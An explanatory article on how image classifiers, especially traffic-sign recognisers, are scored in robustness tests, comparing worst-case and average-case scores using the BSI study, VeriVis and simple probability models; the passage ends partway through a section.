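# Why image classifiers score lower on more complex robustness tests, and what a worst-case score says about ordinary use

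## What a robustness test measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "no entry" for a photograph of a road sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train a network by running it on many labelled examples and correcting these values each time. They hold some pictures back from training to test the finished classifier. The correct label for each test image is the one a careful person would give it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

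Clean accuracy measures how well a classifier does only on the pictures in the test set. A car's camera may photograph the same stop sign at dusk, in rain, from a lower angle or through a dirty lens, and the test set may hold none of those versions. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview page by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists bad weather and damaged or soiled signs and cameras among the conditions in which sign recognition needs to work reliably. *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) says neural networks classify most traffic signs correctly, but *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness* (Awan, 2026) reports on work showing that naturally occurring damage to signs can still cause such networks to misclassify them.

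In a robustness test, the tester deliberately alters the test images, using a set of allowed changes defined in advance. This set is called the transformation family, and an example is all rotations up to 15 degrees in either direction. The robustness property requires the classifier to label an image correctly under every change in the family, and an image that meets this requirement is called robust. If the classifier mislabels a stop sign only at 11.3 degrees, that image is not robust to these rotations.

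A robustness test relies on the correct label staying the same when the image is changed. Mirroring a "turn left" sign turns it into a "turn right" sign, so a classifier that labels the mirrored image "turn right" is correct. If the tester includes mirroring among the changes but keeps the original label, the test will count that correct answer as an error.

### Two scores from one table

Suppose a tester has four test images and a family of five rotations: −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees, where negative angles are to the left. The tester runs the classifier on the twenty resulting pictures and notes whether each label is correct. The results below are invented.

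| Test image | −10° | −5° | 0° | +5° | +10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | correct | correct | correct | correct | **wrong** |
| Give way | **wrong** | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Speed limit 50 | correct | correct | correct | **wrong** | correct |
| No entry | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |

All the unchanged pictures, in the 0° column, are labelled correctly, so clean accuracy is 100%. Seventeen of the twenty cells are correct, so if all five rotations are equally likely, the average-case accuracy, A, is 17/20, or 85%. The robustness score, R, is the share of rows with no errors. Only the no-entry sign's row has none, so R is 1/4, or 25%.

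Both figures are correct, and they describe the same classifier on the same twenty pictures. They differ because they count wrong cells differently. Each wrong cell lowers A by 5 points. It lowers R by 25 points if the rest of its row is correct, and doesn't change R if the row already contains an error.

This makes R depend on how the errors are spread over the images. If all three wrong cells were in the stop sign's row, A would still be 85%, but R would rise to 75%. Someone who knows only that A is 85% can't tell these two classifiers apart, even though they differ in practice because the first has a small weakness on three of the four signs and the second has a large weakness on one.

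A second difference is that A needs a probability distribution and R does not. Equal odds for all five rotations are unrealistic for a road, where most signs stand more or less upright. Suppose instead that a picture has no rotation half the time, 5 degrees either way with a probability of 20% each, and 10 degrees either way with a probability of 5% each. The failing share, s, is the probability that a change drawn from this distribution causes a wrong label. It is 5% for the stop sign, 5% for the give-way sign, 20% for the speed limit and zero for the no-entry sign. The mean is 7.5%, so A rises to 92.5%. R is still 25%, because it depends on which rotations the family contains and not on how likely the tester thinks each one is.

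In symbols, take the *n* test images that the classifier labels correctly when unchanged. Write *x*ᵢ for the i-th image, *y*ᵢ for its correct label, *f* for the classifier and *T* for the transformation family. Image i is robust if *f*(*t*(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ for every transformation *t* in *T*. Then:

R = (number of robust images) / *n*

A = 1 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

where *s*ᵢ is the probability that *f*(*t*(*x*ᵢ)) ≠ *y*ᵢ when *t* comes from the stated distribution over *T*. A robust image has a failing share of zero, which is why R can never be higher than A for the same images and the same family. An image that isn't robust can have a failing share of almost anything. It may fail under half of all allowed changes or under one in a million, and R treats the two cases alike.

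### The BSI traffic-sign study

Real tests have thousands of rows and usually too many columns to write out. One of the more openly described examples is a joint study by the BSI and LatticeFlow, a company in Zurich. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to recognise traffic signs and scored each against a long list of transformation families. The BSI had first looked into testing under varied environmental conditions in 2020, according to its report *Automated driving as an AI application area*.

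The test uses traffic signs because conditions on the road are hard to control. At a border checkpoint that uses face recognition, the operator can control the lighting and tell people where to stand. Nobody can do this for a road sign, which ages, collects dirt and stickers, and is filmed at all hours and in all seasons.

Their pictures came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs used in a 2011 recognition contest. It sorts the signs into 43 classes, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. The images are small, some only 25 pixels across, but people read them very well. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) note that people recognize road signs nearly perfectly in most situations, both in single cropped images and in real driving. This matters for a robustness test because a wrong label counts against the classifier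 only if the sign can be recognized from the image.

The first network, which Berghoff and colleagues call "pre-trained", uses the established Inception-v3 design. It was trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of general photographs, before they adapted it to traffic signs. It takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and reaches a clean accuracy of 99.0%. The second, "self-trained" network has a smaller, related design and was trained from scratch. It takes pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and reaches a clean accuracy of 97.4%.

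Both networks learned from altered pictures as well as original ones, a common practice called data augmentation. The training program cropped images at random to between 0.6 and 1.0 of their original side length and rotated them by up to 15 degrees either way. It also shifted brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by a factor of up to 0.1, and turned one picture in ten grey. We should therefore expect high scores on the families of tests that rotate a sign or change its colours, because training had already included those kinds of change.

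Robustness is scored the same way as R in the invented table. Only images that the network already labels correctly are counted, and an image is robust if the network also labels it correctly under every transformation in the family. The paper supposes a network with 86.5% robustness to rotations up to 15 degrees, meaning that for the other 13.5% of images, the testers found a rotation in that range that produces a wrong label. (The 86.5% is a made-up figure, and neither network scored it.) If a transformation that causes an error exists but the testers don't find one, the image still counts as robust, and the published score is too high.

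If the invented table had a fifth sign that the classifier mislabels even without rotation, clean accuracy would drop from 100% to 80%, but R would stay at 25%, because R is calculated only from images that the classifier labels correctly before rotation. Excluding the other images separates two kinds of error, since a network that is bad at reading signs needs different repairs from one that is good at it but easily thrown off by changes to an image. However, R on its own can make a poor classifier look better than it is, and two networks' scores are based on slightly different sets of images. The self-trained network's score is based on about 12,300 of the 12,630 test images, and the pre-trained network's on about 12,500.

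Multiplying R by the clean accuracy converts it to a share of all test images, including those the network misclassified before any change was made. The self-trained network has an R of 97.6% for rotation and a clean accuracy of 97.4%, so it classifies about 95.1% of all test images correctly both before rotation and under every rotation tested. The correction is small for networks this accurate. It would matter much more for the networks in an earlier traffic-sign benchmark, which Berghoff and colleagues contrast with their own and which had clean accuracies of at most 90%.

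The 2021 scores do not show how robust today's classifiers are. The researchers say that they trained both networks with very limited resources and that they expect the networks in carmakers' vehicles to be more robust on average. The BSI reports that in 2022 it began to develop general requirements and testing tools for AI systems in vehicles. Its staff also wrote *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) with the car-parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. The 2021 scores are still useful because the paper describes the data, the networks, the training changes and the scoring rule, so a reader can see what each percentage is a percentage of. The one serious gap is the exact range of each transformation, for which the paper refers to a separate 2020 technical report by Bielik,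 Tsankov, Krause and Vechev.

### Scores for one transformation at a time

The families in the first round of tests fall into four groups. Some add image noise, the speckle that a poor sensor produces. Some move or reshape the whole picture by rotating, shifting, scaling, shearing, blurring, sharpening or mirroring it (mirroring is used only where it doesn't change the sign's class). Some change the colours. The rest alter individual pixels, each independently of its neighbours, within a budget. An L0 budget limits how many pixels may change, but not by how much. An L-infinity budget lets every pixel change but limits the size of each change.

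Berghoff and colleagues give these robustness scores:

| Transformation family | Self-trained network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| A limited number of pixels (L0) | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| All pixels, each by a limited amount (L-infinity) | 53.5% | 2.1% |

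For hue, rotation, Gaussian noise and brightness, both networks score at least 93.9%. The authors link such differences partly to training: the networks tend to score higher under changes that the training pictures or the augmentation contained. Rotation and hue fit this explanation. Gaussian noise fits less well, since both networks score well on it even though it was not among the augmentation steps. However, real photographs contain some noise, and that may have been enough.

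In the bottom row, under the L-infinity limit, about half of the images are robust for the self-trained network and almost none are for the pre-trained one, even though the pre-trained network has higher clean accuracy and scores better in all six other rows. Neither network is simply "more robust" than the other, because a robustness score applies to a network under a particular transformation family, and the ranking of networks may reverse under a different family.

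This family does so much damage because an L-infinity limit lets the tester change each pixel separately, whereas a brightness change moves all the pixels together. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 separate values and one of 299 by 299 has 268,203, so the larger picture offers far more ways to combine small changes into a harmful pattern. This may partly explain why the pre-trained network does so badly. The paper names input resolution and network structure as partial causes of the differences between scores, but it also says that the tests allowed for resolution, so input size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

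Gaussian noise, like the L-infinity family, changes every pixel independently, but it draws the values at random. The pre-trained network scores 98.8% under Gaussian noise and 2.1% under the L-infinity limit. The comparison is imperfect because the two families may allow changes of different sizes. Still, as in the invented table but on a larger scale, most random patterns seem to be harmless, while a harmful one seems to exist for nearly every image. If so, the pre-trained network's average-case accuracy under small random pixel changes could be very high even though its R is close to zero. The paper reports only worst-case scores, so readers can't check this from its figures.

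When Berghoff and colleagues varied the brightness across the picture, put a sticker on the sign, or applied two transformations at once, most scores were lower than for single transformations.

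## Writing down the property and ranking its complexity

According to the BSI, reliable driving systems have to cope with widely varying light and reflections. This requirement doesn't specify how far the light may vary or what counts as coping, so no program can check it until someone turns it into a property that each image either meets or fails.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, give a general form for such properties with four parts: the classifier *f*, a transformation *t*(*x*; *c*) that changes the image *x* according to a setting *c*, the set *C* of allowed settings, and a checker that accepts or rejects the classifier's output. They call a classifier "locally safe" for an image if the checker accepts its output for every *c* in *C*. If the checker accepts only the correct label, the images for which the classifier is locally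 safe are exactly the robust images. They also define global safety, which is local safety for every possible image. Nobody can try every possible image, so a test can only check local safety, one image at a time.

For "works in changing light", the simplest transformation is a uniform change of brightness. A digital picture stores each pixel as whole numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). The transformation adds the same number *c* to all of them, setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. Pei and colleagues used values of *c* from −100 to 100. The precise requirement is then that the classifier must give the correct label for every *c* in that range.

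The tester still has to check that the correct label survives every setting. Suppose a daylight photograph of a stop sign has letters at a brightness of 200 on a background at 60. Adding 100 gives 255 and 160, subtracting 100 gives 100 and 0, and a person can read the sign in both cases. In a photograph taken at dusk, the letters might be at 70 and the background at 20. Subtracting 100 turns both to 0, which leaves a plain black picture. Any classifier, however good, will probably get it wrong, and the image will count as non-robust. The tester can narrow the range for all images, set a separate range for each image, or leave out the dark ones. Each choice produces a different property, so the written definition should state which one the tester made.

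*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes limiting transformations to the range that does not affect human performance, as estimated from experiments with people. This range becomes a parameter in two kinds of requirement. One requires the system's answers to stay correct within the range, and the other requires only that they stay the same.

A classifier can be consistent without being correct, for example if it labels a certain stop sign "give way" at every brightness. In their experiments on classifiers, Pei and colleagues checked for consistency, requiring the label for the changed picture to match the label for the original. (A looser version accepts any of the original's *k* most likely labels.) This check is practical because it doesn't require knowing the correct label. In the traffic-sign study, a consistent label is also a correct one, because Berghoff and colleagues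 scored only images that the network labelled correctly to begin with.

The right limit also depends on the size of the pictures. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested 24 transformations, covering geometry, noise, blur, lighting and simulated weather, and gave each a maximum strength, such as 30 degrees either way for rotation. They avoided datasets of very small pictures because even the mildest weather effect or blur often distorts such pictures heavily. A blur that averages over a square five pixels wide covers about 2% of the width of a 224-pixel picture and about 16% of a 32-pixel one, so a setting that is harmless for a large picture can ruin a small one.

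### What can make a property more complex

A property becomes more complex when its transformation family becomes larger or freer, which can happen in several ways:

| What grows | Smaller family | Larger family |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Rotation up to 2° | Rotation up to 30° |
| Number of parameters | Shifts sideways | Shifts sideways and up or down |
| Number of distinct images | Three mirror images | 200 levels of brightness |
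| Independent control | One brightness change for the whole picture | A separate change for each region |
| Number of combined transformations | Brightness | Brightness and rotation |

Changing one of these often changes others, but by very different amounts. Widening the brightness range from ±100 to ±120 adds 40 whole-number settings. If the tester keeps the range at ±100 but lets each quarter of the picture change separately, one parameter becomes four, and 201 settings become 201⁴, or about 1.6 billion.

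Independent control increases the number of possible results most when it applies to single pixels, as under the L-infinity limit. If the brightness of a whole picture can change by at most one level, there are three possible results: one level darker, unchanged, and one level brighter. When each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour picture can change independently, still by at most one level, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible results, a number with 1,466 digits. This count ignores values already at the ends of the scale.

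Combining transformations also multiplies the possibilities, since every setting of one can go with every setting of the other.

### Only nested families have a certain order

Two families are nested if one contains every transformation in the other. The family of rotations up to 15 degrees includes every rotation up to 2 degrees, so an image that fails at 1.5 degrees fails both tests. The tester therefore knows, before running either test, that the larger family is at least as demanding as the smaller one for every image and every classifier.

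When neither of two families contains the other, the larger one is not certain to give the lower score, even if both are of the same kind. For example, rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction cover a span of 30 degrees. Rotations of up to 20 degrees to the right cover a span of only 20, but they include an 18-degree turn that the first family lacks. A classifier that struggles only with strong turns to the right will do worse on the second family, despite its smaller span.

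A set with more members doesn't necessarily rank as more complex either. The invented table of four signs used five rotations: −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees. Steps of 3 degrees from −9 to 9 would give seven rotations but leave out the 10-degree turn at which the stop sign failed.

There is even less basis for comparing fifteen degrees of rotation with one sticker, because neither change to a sign can reproduce the other. Counting parameters would make the sticker property more complex, since a rotation has one, the angle, while a sticker that varies in position, size and orientation has at least four. That count is a fair description of the two families of changes, but it doesn't predict the scores. A network trained on pictures with many stickers and no tilted signs could easily score lower on the rotations.

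Even a wider range of rotations may not contain a narrower one if different programs produce the pictures. Pei and colleagues tested rotations up to 2 degrees, Berghoff and colleagues used 15 in a made-up example, and Sehwag and colleagues mention 30, so judged by angle alone, each family contains the one before. But rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which one program may fill with black and another with copies of the nearest pixels. One program may also round each pixel to the nearest position while another blends neighbouring pixels. A 2-degree rotation in one test may then produce a picture that appears nowhere in the other. Scores from separate papers are also hard to compare because they come from different networks and different photographs.

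### Uneven light and stickers in the BSI study

Sunlight rarely brightens a whole sign evenly. A tree may shade the left half while the right half reflects the sun. Berghoff and colleagues therefore extended their uniform brightness test to adaptive brightness, in which some parts of the picture become brighter and others darker. They consider this more realistic because of the way surfaces absorb and reflect light.

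Uniform brightness is the special case in which all parts happen to change by the same amount. Provided that the two tests used the same limits, the families are nested, and adaptive brightness is certain to be the more demanding. Nesting alone gives no idea by how much, and here the difference was very large:

| Transformation family | Self-trained network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness | 93.9% | 96.6% |
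| Adaptive brightness | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% |

The networks become "much more brittle", as Berghoff and colleagues write. The self-trained network lost 56.5 points and the pre-trained one lost 40.5. Both were trained on images with random brightness changes, but the paper describes no training step that brightened one part of a sign and darkened another. This may explain some of the drop, although the far larger number of possible patterns would probably have lowered the scores anyway.

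Uneven light can be written down in other ways besides adaptive brightness. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied shadows, localized patches of light and simulated obstructions as separate changes, all designed to look physically plausible. A shadow with a sharp edge belongs to an adaptive brightness family only if the regions are fine enough to follow that edge and the limits allow a change that strong. Otherwise the two families overlap only partly, if at all, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

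The sticker property places one sticker on the sign and varies its position, size and orientation. Berghoff and colleagues chose it because stickers are common on signs in large cities. The property also shows why the label check matters, since a sticker over the first digit of a speed limit can leave even a careful person unable to tell 30 from 80. A sensible version limits the sticker's size and keeps it off any part that a person needs to identify the sign.

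Scores are not a reliable way to rank properties by complexity. Both networks scored lower with the sticker than under adaptive brightness, but that does not make the sticker the more complex property. In the pixel tests under the L-infinity limit, the pre-trained network scored far lower than it did with a sticker, while the self-trained network scored well above its sticker result. Whether the sticker family or the L-infinity family is harder therefore depends on the network, and neither family contains the other.

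### How VeriVis counts distinct images

Berghoff and colleagues' rotation property, like every other property of this kind, covers a continuous range of angles. There are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but Pei and colleagues built a program, VeriVis, that can test all of them. A digital picture has a limited number of pixel positions and brightness values, so many slightly different angles give exactly the same picture after rounding. VeriVis finds the angles at which the picture changes and tests each distinct picture once.

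For example, in a picture of 3 by 3 pixels, the centre pixel can have the coordinates (0, 0) and the pixel to its right (1, 0). When the picture turns by an angle *c*, the exact position of the right-hand pixel moves along a circle to (cos *c*, sin *c*). The program then rounds this to the nearest whole-number position. The rounding boundaries lie halfway between pixels, at −0.5 and 0.5 in each direction.

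Below 30 degrees, sin *c* is less than 0.5, so the pixel stays at (1, 0). At 30 degrees its exact position is about (0.87, 0.5), which rounds up to (1, 1). Past 60 degrees, cos *c* is less than 0.5, so the pixel moves to (0, 1). In a full turn it occupies only eight positions, the original and seven new ones.

The corner pixels follow a larger circle, which crosses the boundaries at about 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. The centre pixel never moves. So between no rotation and a quarter turn, the arrangement of the nine pixels can change only at about 24.3, 30, 60 and 65.7 degrees, which leaves at most five versions of the picture. Testing the picture at 0, 27, 45, 63 and 90 degrees covers every angle in that range.

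In general, if a pixel starts at (*i*, *j*) and meets a boundary at (*i*′, *j*′), the angle of that crossing is

*c* = arccos[(*ii*′ + *jj*′) / (*i*² + *j*²)]

because turning a pixel doesn't change its distance from the centre. VeriVis collects these angles for every pixel, sorts them and removes duplicates. Pei and colleagues call the values on the resulting list critical parameter values. The program makes similar lists for other transformations. For brightness this is easy, since adding 12.3 or 12.4 to a whole-number pixel value gives the same result after rounding, and only whole-number changes need testing.

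Larger pictures have far more critical angles because the extra pixels are at the outside, where the paths are longest. Between −2 and 2 degrees, a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre moves about 3.5 places up and 3.5 down, crossing six boundaries. A pixel 10 places from the centre moves only about a third of a place each way and crosses none.

For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, Pei and colleagues give these maximum numbers of critical values:

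| Transformation | Allowed settings | Critical values, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Three kinds of mirroring | 3 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 |
| Translation | Up to 10 pixels each way, in two directions | 400 |
| Contrast | Multiplied by 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 |
| Occlusion | A fixed mask in any position | 33,856 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 |
| Scaling | Multiplied by 0.99 to 1.01, in two directions | 244,036 |

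(Some of the smaller figures leave out a step. There are 201 whole numbers from −100 to 100, counting zero, and 441 pairs of whole-number shifts from −10 to 10.)

The introduction to their paper gives 95,496 rotations for pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, but the detailed table gives 225,552 for that size. A rough calculation supports the table. In a 224-by-224 picture, the average pixel crosses nearly eight boundaries between −2 and 2 degrees, so all 50,176 pixels make about 392,000 crossings. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so the pixels come in groups of four that cross boundaries at the same angles. Dividing by four leaves about 98,000, close to the table's 95,496 for this size. The same calculation for 299 pixels gives about 233,000.

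A transformation with more parameters doesn't necessarily have more critical values. Rotation has one parameter and up to 95,496 critical values, while translation has two parameters and 400 critical values. A larger visible change doesn't necessarily mean more critical values either. Scaling a 224-pixel picture by 1% moves its outermost pixels by about one place, which few people would notice, but it has over a thousand times as many critical values as a brightness change that can turn mid-grey almost black. Many of the scaled pictures must be nearly identical.

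The count does predict well how much computation a complete test requires. On a laptop with a graphics processor, VeriVis took an average of 5 seconds per image to test VGG-19, a large image classifier, for brightness, and 714.5 seconds for rotation. It checked about 170 versions of an image per second. At that speed, testing all 1.6 billion brightness patterns for one image divided into quarters would take about 110 days. Complete testing is practical for uniform brightness changes but far too slow for most families of changes that vary parts of the image independently.

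### Complexity of the model and of the task

VeriVis sends pictures to a classifier and checks the labels that come out. This requires no access to the classifier's inner workings, so Pei and colleagues could also use it on commercial image services from companies such as Google and Amazon. For a given picture size, the list of critical values is the same for small and large networks. Adding layers or adjustable values therefore makes the model more complex without changing the complexity of the rotation property.

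Input size is an exception, at least if complexity means the number of distinct images. The pre-trained traffic-sign network takes 299-by-299-pixel pictures, for which VeriVis would find up to 225,552 critical angles within 2 degrees. The self-trained network's 32-by-32 pictures would have at most a few hundred, if the tester rotated them at that size with the same rounding. Measured by range or number of parameters, the property is still equally complex for both networks.

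The classification task itself can be complex. A task with 43 kinds of sign is more complex than one that asks only whether a sign is a stop sign, and this can affect robustness even when the transformation family stays the same. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks of the same design to distinguish anywhere from two classes to all ten, merging the rest into one class called "other". They trained the networks on pictures altered to cause errors, so that the networks would learn to resist such changes.

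Merging classes trivially makes a test easier, because confusing two members of the same group no longer counts as a mistake. Qian and colleagues removed this advantage by testing every network on the same final task, deciding whether a picture belonged to one chosen class, and counting only changes to the picture that caused an error on that task. With the same limits on the changes, accuracy still fell as the number of classes in training rose. Reducing the number from ten to six helped little, but reducing it to four or two helped considerably. When networks were trained and tested on unaltered pictures, accuracy instead rose slightly with more classes.

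A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes may therefore score lower than one with five under the same rotations, even though the rotation property is no more complex for the first classifier.

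## Why a larger family lowers the score

By the definition of a robust image, the robustness score can only fall or stay the same when a transformation family grows. How far it falls depends on the classifier, so a tester has to use models and measurements to determine the size of the drop.

### What nesting guarantees

Take two nested families, *T* and *T*′, where *T*′ contains every transformation in *T* and possibly more. Suppose an image is robust to *T*′, so that the classifier labels it correctly under every member of *T*′. Every member of *T* is also a member of *T*′, so the classifier labels the image correctly under every member of *T* too, and the image is robust to *T*. The images robust to *T*′ therefore all belong to the group robust to *T*. Both scores divide by the same *n*, because the unchanged pictures are the same in both tests, and so

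R(*T*′) ≤ R(*T*)

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, only that the classifier, test images and correct labels are the same for both families. It applies to true scores, so a tester whose search misses failures may well publish a higher figure for the larger family.

The invented table of four road signs illustrates the inequality. With no rotation, R is 100%. With rotations of −5, 0 and 5 degrees, the speed-limit sign no longer counts as correct, so R falls to 75%. With all five rotations, the stop and give-way signs no longer count either, and R falls to 25%.

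The score can also stay the same when the family grows. If the tester adds a turn of 3 degrees and the classifier labels all four signs correctly, R stays at 25%. It also stays at 25% if the new turn causes an error only on the stop sign, which already counts as an error. A score near zero can fall only slightly, because most of the images already count as errors. The pre-trained traffic-sign network scored 2.1% under the L-infinity limit, so widening that limit could lower its score by at most 2.1 points.

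The inequality also doesn't determine how fast the score falls as the family grows. Widening the rotation limit from 2 to 4 degrees might leave the score unchanged or reduce it to zero. The inequality applies only when one family contains the other.

A similar argument applies when the tester keeps the family and changes the checker. If the checker accepts the original image's two most likely labels instead of only the first, every image that passed before still passes. Pei and colleagues found that accepting a second label greatly reduced the number of failures, and that each further label reduced it less.

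### Average-case accuracy can rise at the same time

A can rise when the family grows. It was 85% for the five equally likely rotations in the invented table. Suppose the tester adds four small rotations, of −2, −1, 1 and 2 degrees, and the classifier makes no mistakes on them. Now 33 of 36 cells are correct, so A rises to 91.7%, while R stays at 25%.

The two scores can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the classifier misreads the no-entry sign at 2 degrees and gets the other new cells right. Then 32 of 36 cells are correct, and A still rises to 88.9%. But the no-entry sign was the last robust image, so R falls to zero.

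In general, if the new members receive a total probability *w* and the old ones keep their relative odds, then

A′ = (1 − *w*)A + *w*B

where B is the accuracy on the new members alone. A rises whenever B is higher than the old A. Someone who reports only A can make a classifier look better by padding the test with changes too small to matter.

### A model with independent chances

A simple model shows how quickly R can fall while A stands still. Suppose a family contains N distinct changes, the classifier fails under each with probability *p*, and one failure makes no other more or less likely. An image is robust only if it survives all N, which happens with probability

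R = (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* at 1% and all changes equally likely:

| N | R | A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

R halves with every 69 additional changes. The classifier is equally good in all four rows, and a driver who met one randomly chosen change at a time would notice no difference between the rows.

Much rarer failures also matter once N is large. VeriVis, the program that tests every distinct picture a transformation can produce, finds up to 244,036 versions of a 224-by-224 picture under scaling of 1%. If each version had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an error, R would be about 78%. A tester who tried 10,000 randomly scaled pictures would probably see no error.

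Real scores usually fall more slowly than this because failures cluster. A classifier that misclassifies a stop sign at 11.3 degrees will probably misclassify it at 11.4 degrees too. Suppose 1,000 settings form ten blocks of 100, and within a block the classifier either always succeeds or always fails. The image then has ten chances to fail instead of 1,000. If each block has a 1% probability of failure, R is 90%, compared with 0.004% under the independent model. A is 99% in both cases.

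Failures also cluster on difficult images. Suppose half the images never fail and each of the others has a 2% chance of failing under each change. A is again 99%, but for N = 100, R is 57% instead of 37%, and it never drops below 50%, however large N becomes. As long as the failures within each image are independent, spreading them unevenly over the images cannot lower R. This is because the function (1 − *s*)ᴺ curves upwards in *s*, so its average over many images is at least as high as its value at the average *s*.

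R can also be lower than its value under the independent model. If every image failed under exactly one of 100 changes, A would be 99% and R would be zero.

### Testing the model on VeriVis results

Pei and colleagues report that the number of verified images, those for which VeriVis found no failure, decreased as the number of distinct settings grew. This is the expected direction, even though their families aren't nested. However, the figures they print can't show the trend, because they give verified shares only for MobileNet, on 100,000 ImageNet test pictures, under four transformations with three or four settings each. The paper's headline average of 31.7% verified images equals the mean of those four shares.

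The same four transformations do allow a test of the independent model. Median smoothing, erosion and dilation replace each pixel with the middle, darkest or brightest value in a small square around it. For each, the paper also gives the average number of failing settings per image, from which one can calculate how many images would survive if failures were independent:

| Transformation | Settings | Average failing settings | Verified images, if independent | Verified images, measured |
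|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 1.8 | 9% | 28.5% |
| Erosion | 4 | 2.0 | 6% | 34.6% |
| Dilation | 4 | 2.8 | 1% | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 1.4 | 15% | 32.8% |

The model that assumes independent failures predicts far too low a score, even when each picture has only three or four chances to fail. This is because some pictures are classified correctly under every setting, while others are misclassified under most of them.

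The comparison is weakened because the average numbers of failing settings come from only ten pictures. Those ten were not quite typical. They averaged 2.8 failing dilation settings out of 4, but if 31.0% of all test images have no dilation failure, the average for the full set can't exceed 2.76. Still, the ten pictures would have to be a very unlikely sample for failures to be independent. Independent failures would leave 34.6% of images intact under erosion only if the average were about 0.9 failing settings, less than half the measured 2.0.

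The table also shows that a small family can give a low score if its members change the picture drastically. There are only three reflections, but two of them turn the picture upside down. MobileNet labelled 70.7% of the unchanged pictures correctly. VeriVis checks only for consistency, but even if every verified image were labelled correctly, R would be at most 49% for erosion and 40% for median smoothing.

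For larger families, Pei and colleagues give only the average number of failures. Dividing it by the maximum number of distinct settings gives a rough failing share for MobileNet (shear slants the picture sideways or upwards):

| Transformation | Settings, at most | Average failing settings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 200 | 23.2 | 12% |
| Translation | 400 | 61 | 15% |
| Contrast | 32,512 | 5,207.6 | 16% |
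| Occlusion | 33,856 | 3,960.5 | 12% |
| Rotation | 95,496 | 11,459.3 | 12% |
| Scaling | 244,036 | 1,239.7 | 0.5% |
| Shear | 250,000 | 10.1 | 0.004% |

From brightness to rotation, the number of settings and the number of failures both grow nearly 500-fold, so the share of settings that fail hardly changes. The raw counts alone would make MobileNet seem hundreds of times worse at handling rotation than brightness. Scaling and shear don't follow this pattern because their ranges are so narrow.

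These averages also cover only ten pictures each, so they are very unstable for the largest families. A single picture that fails under every shear setting adds 25,000 to the average. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two closely related networks with the same input size, average 710.5 and 61,592.9 shear failures, but a difference based on ten pictures doesn't establish that VGG-19 is 87 times more sensitive to shear.

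The score also depends on where the failures occur within the range of settings. For one picture, Pei and colleagues found that average smoothing tended to cause an error whenever the smoothing window was larger than six pixels. When failures start at a threshold like this, an image is robust if the classifier gets it right at the strongest setting. Widening the range therefore lowers the score, but enlarging the family with finer steps within the same range does not. With brightness, the failures for a picture followed no obvious pattern, so a tester can't judge the picture by the strongest setting, and each additional level is another chance to fail. The researchers say that most of their transformations looked more like brightness than smoothing.

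They also widened some families directly. For example, they tested Dave-orig, an open-source driving network that outputs a steering angle, and counted a failure when the angle changed by more than a set tolerance. When they widened the rotation range by half, from 2 to 3 degrees either way, the average number of failures rose by a factor of 2.6, from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1.

The added rotations must therefore be harsher than the old ones. Dave-orig takes pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, which have up to 8,370 distinct rotations within 2 degrees. By a rough calculation, 3 degrees gives about half as many again, or 12,600. The failing share would then rise from 16% to 28%, and among the added rotations alone it would be a little over half. (The paper's main table gives 1,207 failures for the same network and range, not 1,360.5, without an explanation. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

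### Changes in many directions at once

When every pixel can change independently, there are too many possible changes to count, so it is easier to treat them geometrically. A picture with *d* brightness values is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a change to the picture is a step in that space. The length of the step is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The classifier switches to another label at the decision boundary, and the distance from the picture to that boundary depends on the direction of the step.

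Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard explain this with a toy task in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). Each picture contains either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a very small amount *a* in the vertical pictures, and darker by *a* in the horizontal ones. A classifier can therefore get every picture right by adding up the pixel values, without using the line's direction.

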